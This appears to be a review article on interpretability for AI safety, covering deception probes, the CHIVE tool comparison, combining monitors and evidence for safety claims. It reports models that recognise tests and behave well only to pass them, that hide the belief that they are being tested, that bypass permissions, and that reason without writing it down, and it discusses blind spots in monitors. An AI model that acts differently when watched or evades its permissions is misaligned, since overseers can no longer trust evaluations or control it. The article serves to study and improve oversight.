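Nanda recommends that researchers pick a *proxy task*, an objective test that tracks progress towards a larger safety goal. Examples include finding a hidden goal that was deliberately given to a model and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. He advises trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail. He welcomes curiosity-driven work but thinks it should end with a proxy task as a check.

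The post's main example is Anthropic's pre-release test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and took the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

Discovering that the 0% was misleading did not require a theory of how the model represents tests. But treating 8% as the true rate would require more evidence, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and subtracting it may have changed the model's behaviour in other ways. Researchers could check for such side effects by subtracting random vectors of the same length.

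### The cost of validation

In *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, Boxo argues that researchers who build a tool without understanding the model will need that understanding later, when they validate the tool. To validate a deception probe, they have to label lies correctly and show that the probe detects more than an instruction to lie. They can avoid the instruction by training a model to misbehave for study (a *model organism*), but then they have to show that the model misbehaves for the intended reason.

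Boxo also points out that a probe score means little without the scores of harmless models for comparison. Suppose harmless models have average scores anywhere from 0 to 2, depending on how developers fine-tuned them. A suspect model with a score of 1.5 would look alarming next to a harmless model with a score of 0.2, but it would be within the normal range. To learn that range, researchers would need many harmless models trained in different ways, and they would have to account for differences in response length and style.

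Boxo's objection is narrower than the title suggests and mostly concerns properties that nobody can judge from the text alone. Boxo considers probes a reasonable way to detect jailbreaks, because a person can read the text and decide whether the probe was right. Extensive tests of behaviour, Boxo allows, may also turn out to be good enough for labelling deception.

Another critique, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects to how pragmatists select their tools. If researchers keep whatever beats a baseline, they will end up with tools that pass tests but may not help anyone understand a model. Some tools will also beat the baseline by luck, just as some voxels in the dead salmon seemed active. Repeating the comparison on fresh data would expose most of these, but it wouldn't show whether a tool that reliably beats the baseline will still work on a different kind of model.

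Readers of Nanda's post also disagreed about whether proxy tasks would discourage deeper discoveries. One commented that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so researchers who insist on a foreseeable benefit may miss the most important science. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both could be right, since a field can fund some research without a proxy task and still refuse to rely on a tool until it passes one.

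The critics' strongest point concerns cases that testers can't produce, such as a future model that recognises every test. The Sonnet 4.5 result shows that this is a practical problem and that a simple tool can partly correct for it. Pragmatists can add that no existing theory covers these cases either.

### Bounds for real networks

Some researchers hope to develop a theory that covers tools now used outside their guarantees. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that every explanation of a network leaves out detail. For example, a small SAE may have one latent for scientists, while a larger one has separate latents for Einstein and Turing. They want a bound on how much the omitted detail can affect the behaviour being explained.

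Tests on ordinary inputs can miss this effect. Suppose an explanation omits 1,000 small influences on an output, each of size 0.001. If their signs are random on ordinary inputs, the total error is typically about 0.03. If an unusual input gives them all the same sign, the error is 1.

Greenspan and colleagues propose to adapt *renormalisation*, a framework from physics. Physicists average over the finest details of a system, then adjust the remaining quantities so that the coarser description predicts the same large-scale measurements. Repeating this shows which details matter more at larger scales and which matter less. In physics, scale usually means something like distance or energy. In a language model, it could be the length of the context or the order of the kernel's eigenfunctions, and nobody yet knows which choice would work.

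They don't claim that neural networks can be renormalised in the strict sense, and they would accept a diagnostic where they can't prove a bound. This is a research programme, so a developer can't use it to certify a model today. But a bound of this kind would show how much a given reconstruction error matters, the question that made the SAE work so hard to judge.

### Matching evidence to claims

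Joshi and colleagues demand that researchers provide the type of evidence that a claim requires, which researchers can do now. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's classification, which separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and *counterfactuals*, or what would have happened in a particular case. The table gives their example of a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Question | What a "yes" supports | What it leaves open |
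|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Does changing the activations change the refusal rate? | The change works under the tested conditions | Whether this is the main mechanism, and whether the change works against new jailbreaks |
| Would a certain change have made the model refuse this prompt? | The change would have worked in this case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

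An average effect can hide very different individual effects. If a change in the activations raises the refusal rate from 40% to 60%, it may have made the model refuse an extra 20% of prompts without affecting the rest, or it may have reversed the model's response to every prompt. A developer would want to know which before using the change as a safeguard.

Joshi and colleagues also want proofs that a method can recover its target. They give the example of a *sparse shift autoencoder*, whose guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the model. The autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it can't separate them. A user can look for this problem in the data, which is easier than checking whether a network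 is wide enough for a kernel theorem.

They see causal analysis as complementary to pragmatic interpretability. A proxy task shows that a tool worked in one setting, and a causal analysis can help explain where else it should work.

### A test of tools that read activations

Nanda's suggested proxy tasks included predicting which prompt changes will affect a behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, which produces such tasks automatically. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model looks through them for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then tries to find the cause by running 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs in new responses. A separate model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

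The researchers don't treat these explanations as ground truth, because a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They use only the measured results of the experiments. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so individual results are reliable only for large effects. This uncertainty doesn't obviously favor any of the methods they compared.

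In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also make five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The tool was an SAE, an *activation oracle* (a language model trained to answer questions about activations), or a *natural-language autoencoder* (which translates activations into text). None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and after attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better.

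The tools sometimes helped. In one case, a model made a coding mistake because of misleading parameter names, and the natural-language autoencoder described the model as generating a random integer between "min" and "max", which pointed the agent to the right cause. But other outputs lacked the relevant information or misled the agent, which cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

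So the tools supplied correlations when the task required causes, as Joshi and colleagues would have predicted. The result also supports the pragmatists, since researchers found the problem only by comparing the tools with a simple baseline. The tools could still help with harder cases, because most of the behaviours tested were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story, and the transcript may have contained everything needed to explain them. Karvonen and colleagues, who did the work at Anthropic, still consider the result discouraging, because researchers don't yet have reason to trust a tool on complex cases if it adds nothing on simple, checkable ones.

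### Suggesting a hypothesis

A tool needs the least theoretical support when it only suggests what to investigate next. A wrong suggestion wastes some effort but does no further harm if someone tests it before acting on it, so the tool is good enough if people find more with it than without it. If one suggestion in ten is right and each takes 30 new responses to check, finding a real cause takes about 300 responses on average. A tool that was right one time in five would halve that.

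By this standard, natural-language autoencoders look better than they did in CHIVE. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how one copy of a language model turns an activation into a description and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. Even so, AI agents with this tool outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

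Three of the researchers also worked on CHIVE, where they chose all three tools because each had helped in earlier investigations of this kind. The results probably differed because a fine-tuned model can have a hidden behaviour that doesn't appear in an ordinary transcript, so its activations contain more that the investigator doesn't already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they corroborated these findings with independent methods.

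The right baseline depends on what data the user has. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword or similarity search. Someone without labels can't train such a classifier, so the relevant comparison for them is with keyword or similarity search. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

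### One monitor among several

A monitor needs stronger evidence, because people may rely on it without checking each result. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team was concentrating on research that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, after years of working towards a full account of how networks function. One reason is that reading a model's output and written reasoning may become a less effective way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

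Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood.

These developments also limit how long a comparison like CHIVE stays valid. Reading the transcript is a strong baseline while models write down most of what matters. If they stop, a tool that adds nothing now may become necessary. Researchers will therefore have to repeat the comparison with each new generation of models.

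An additional monitor is useful if it catches failures that the existing ones miss without adding too many false alarms. Several imperfect monitors can be very effective together, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of deceptive responses. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.1%. But if 5% of deceptive responses are of a kind that none of them can detect, perhaps because they all learned from lies that researchers had requested, then together they miss just over 5%, even if the rest of their misses are independent.

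| Number of monitors | Missed by all, independent errors | Missed by all, shared 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Adding a second monitor removes nearly half of the misses, and after that more monitors barely help. With three monitors, a developer who assumed they were independent would underestimate the miss rate by a factor of 50. Extra monitors can also raise the overall false positive rate. If three monitors each have a 1% false positive rate and any of them can raise an alarm, up to 3% of honest responses will trigger one. To keep the total at 1%, the developer would have to make each monitor less sensitive, which could cancel out the small benefit of adding the third.

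Developers can look for shared errors by counting how often two monitors miss the same known failures. If each misses 20 out of 200, independence predicts about two shared misses, while the blind spot in the table would produce about ten. But this works only if the 200 failures include the kind that neither monitor can detect. If the testers haven't thought of that kind, the monitors may look independent when they aren't.

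Kantamneni and colleagues found no combination of SAE probes and ordinary baselines that consistently beat combinations of baselines alone. Both kinds of probe read the same activations and learned from the same labels, so they may have made many of the same mistakes. The SAE probes may also have been too weak to contribute. Combining monitors that use different evidence, as Google did with a probe and a language model for Gemini, seems more promising. But monitors that learned from the same labels could still miss a kind of deception that the labellers had overlooked.

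### Supporting a claim that a model is safe

The demands on a tool are highest when a developer cites its results as evidence that a model is safe, because the result is then usually that the tool found nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and uses a test that raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless models. The next table shows how the test result should change that estimate, depending on how often the test detects models with such a goal.

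| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden goal after no alarm | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 92% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 53% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |

An alarm is strong evidence that a model is dangerous even if the test detects only half of the dangerous models. The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the detection rate is high, and even a perfect record on model organisms would show a high rate only for similar models. An imperfect tool can therefore give a developer a good reason to delay a release long before it can give one to go ahead. Even a decision to delay requires a known false alarm rate across harmless models, which Boxo expects to be difficult to measure.

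Developers also make safety claims about a model's motives. Karvonen and colleagues discuss an example from one of Anthropic's *system cards*, its reports on testing new models. The card said that a model had bypassed its permissions but saw this as a legitimate strategy. That is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought this was forbidden. A description of the model's activations can't establish that on its own, so Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on tools that produce such descriptions as merely suggestive.

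They would also like system cards to separate what a tool revealed from what a reader could see in the transcript, since most case studies don't include that comparison. To test the claim about permissions, researchers could make clear to the model that the bypass is forbidden and see whether it still uses it. A clean test is often hard to design, because an edit that changes what the model thinks is allowed may also make it suspect that someone is watching.
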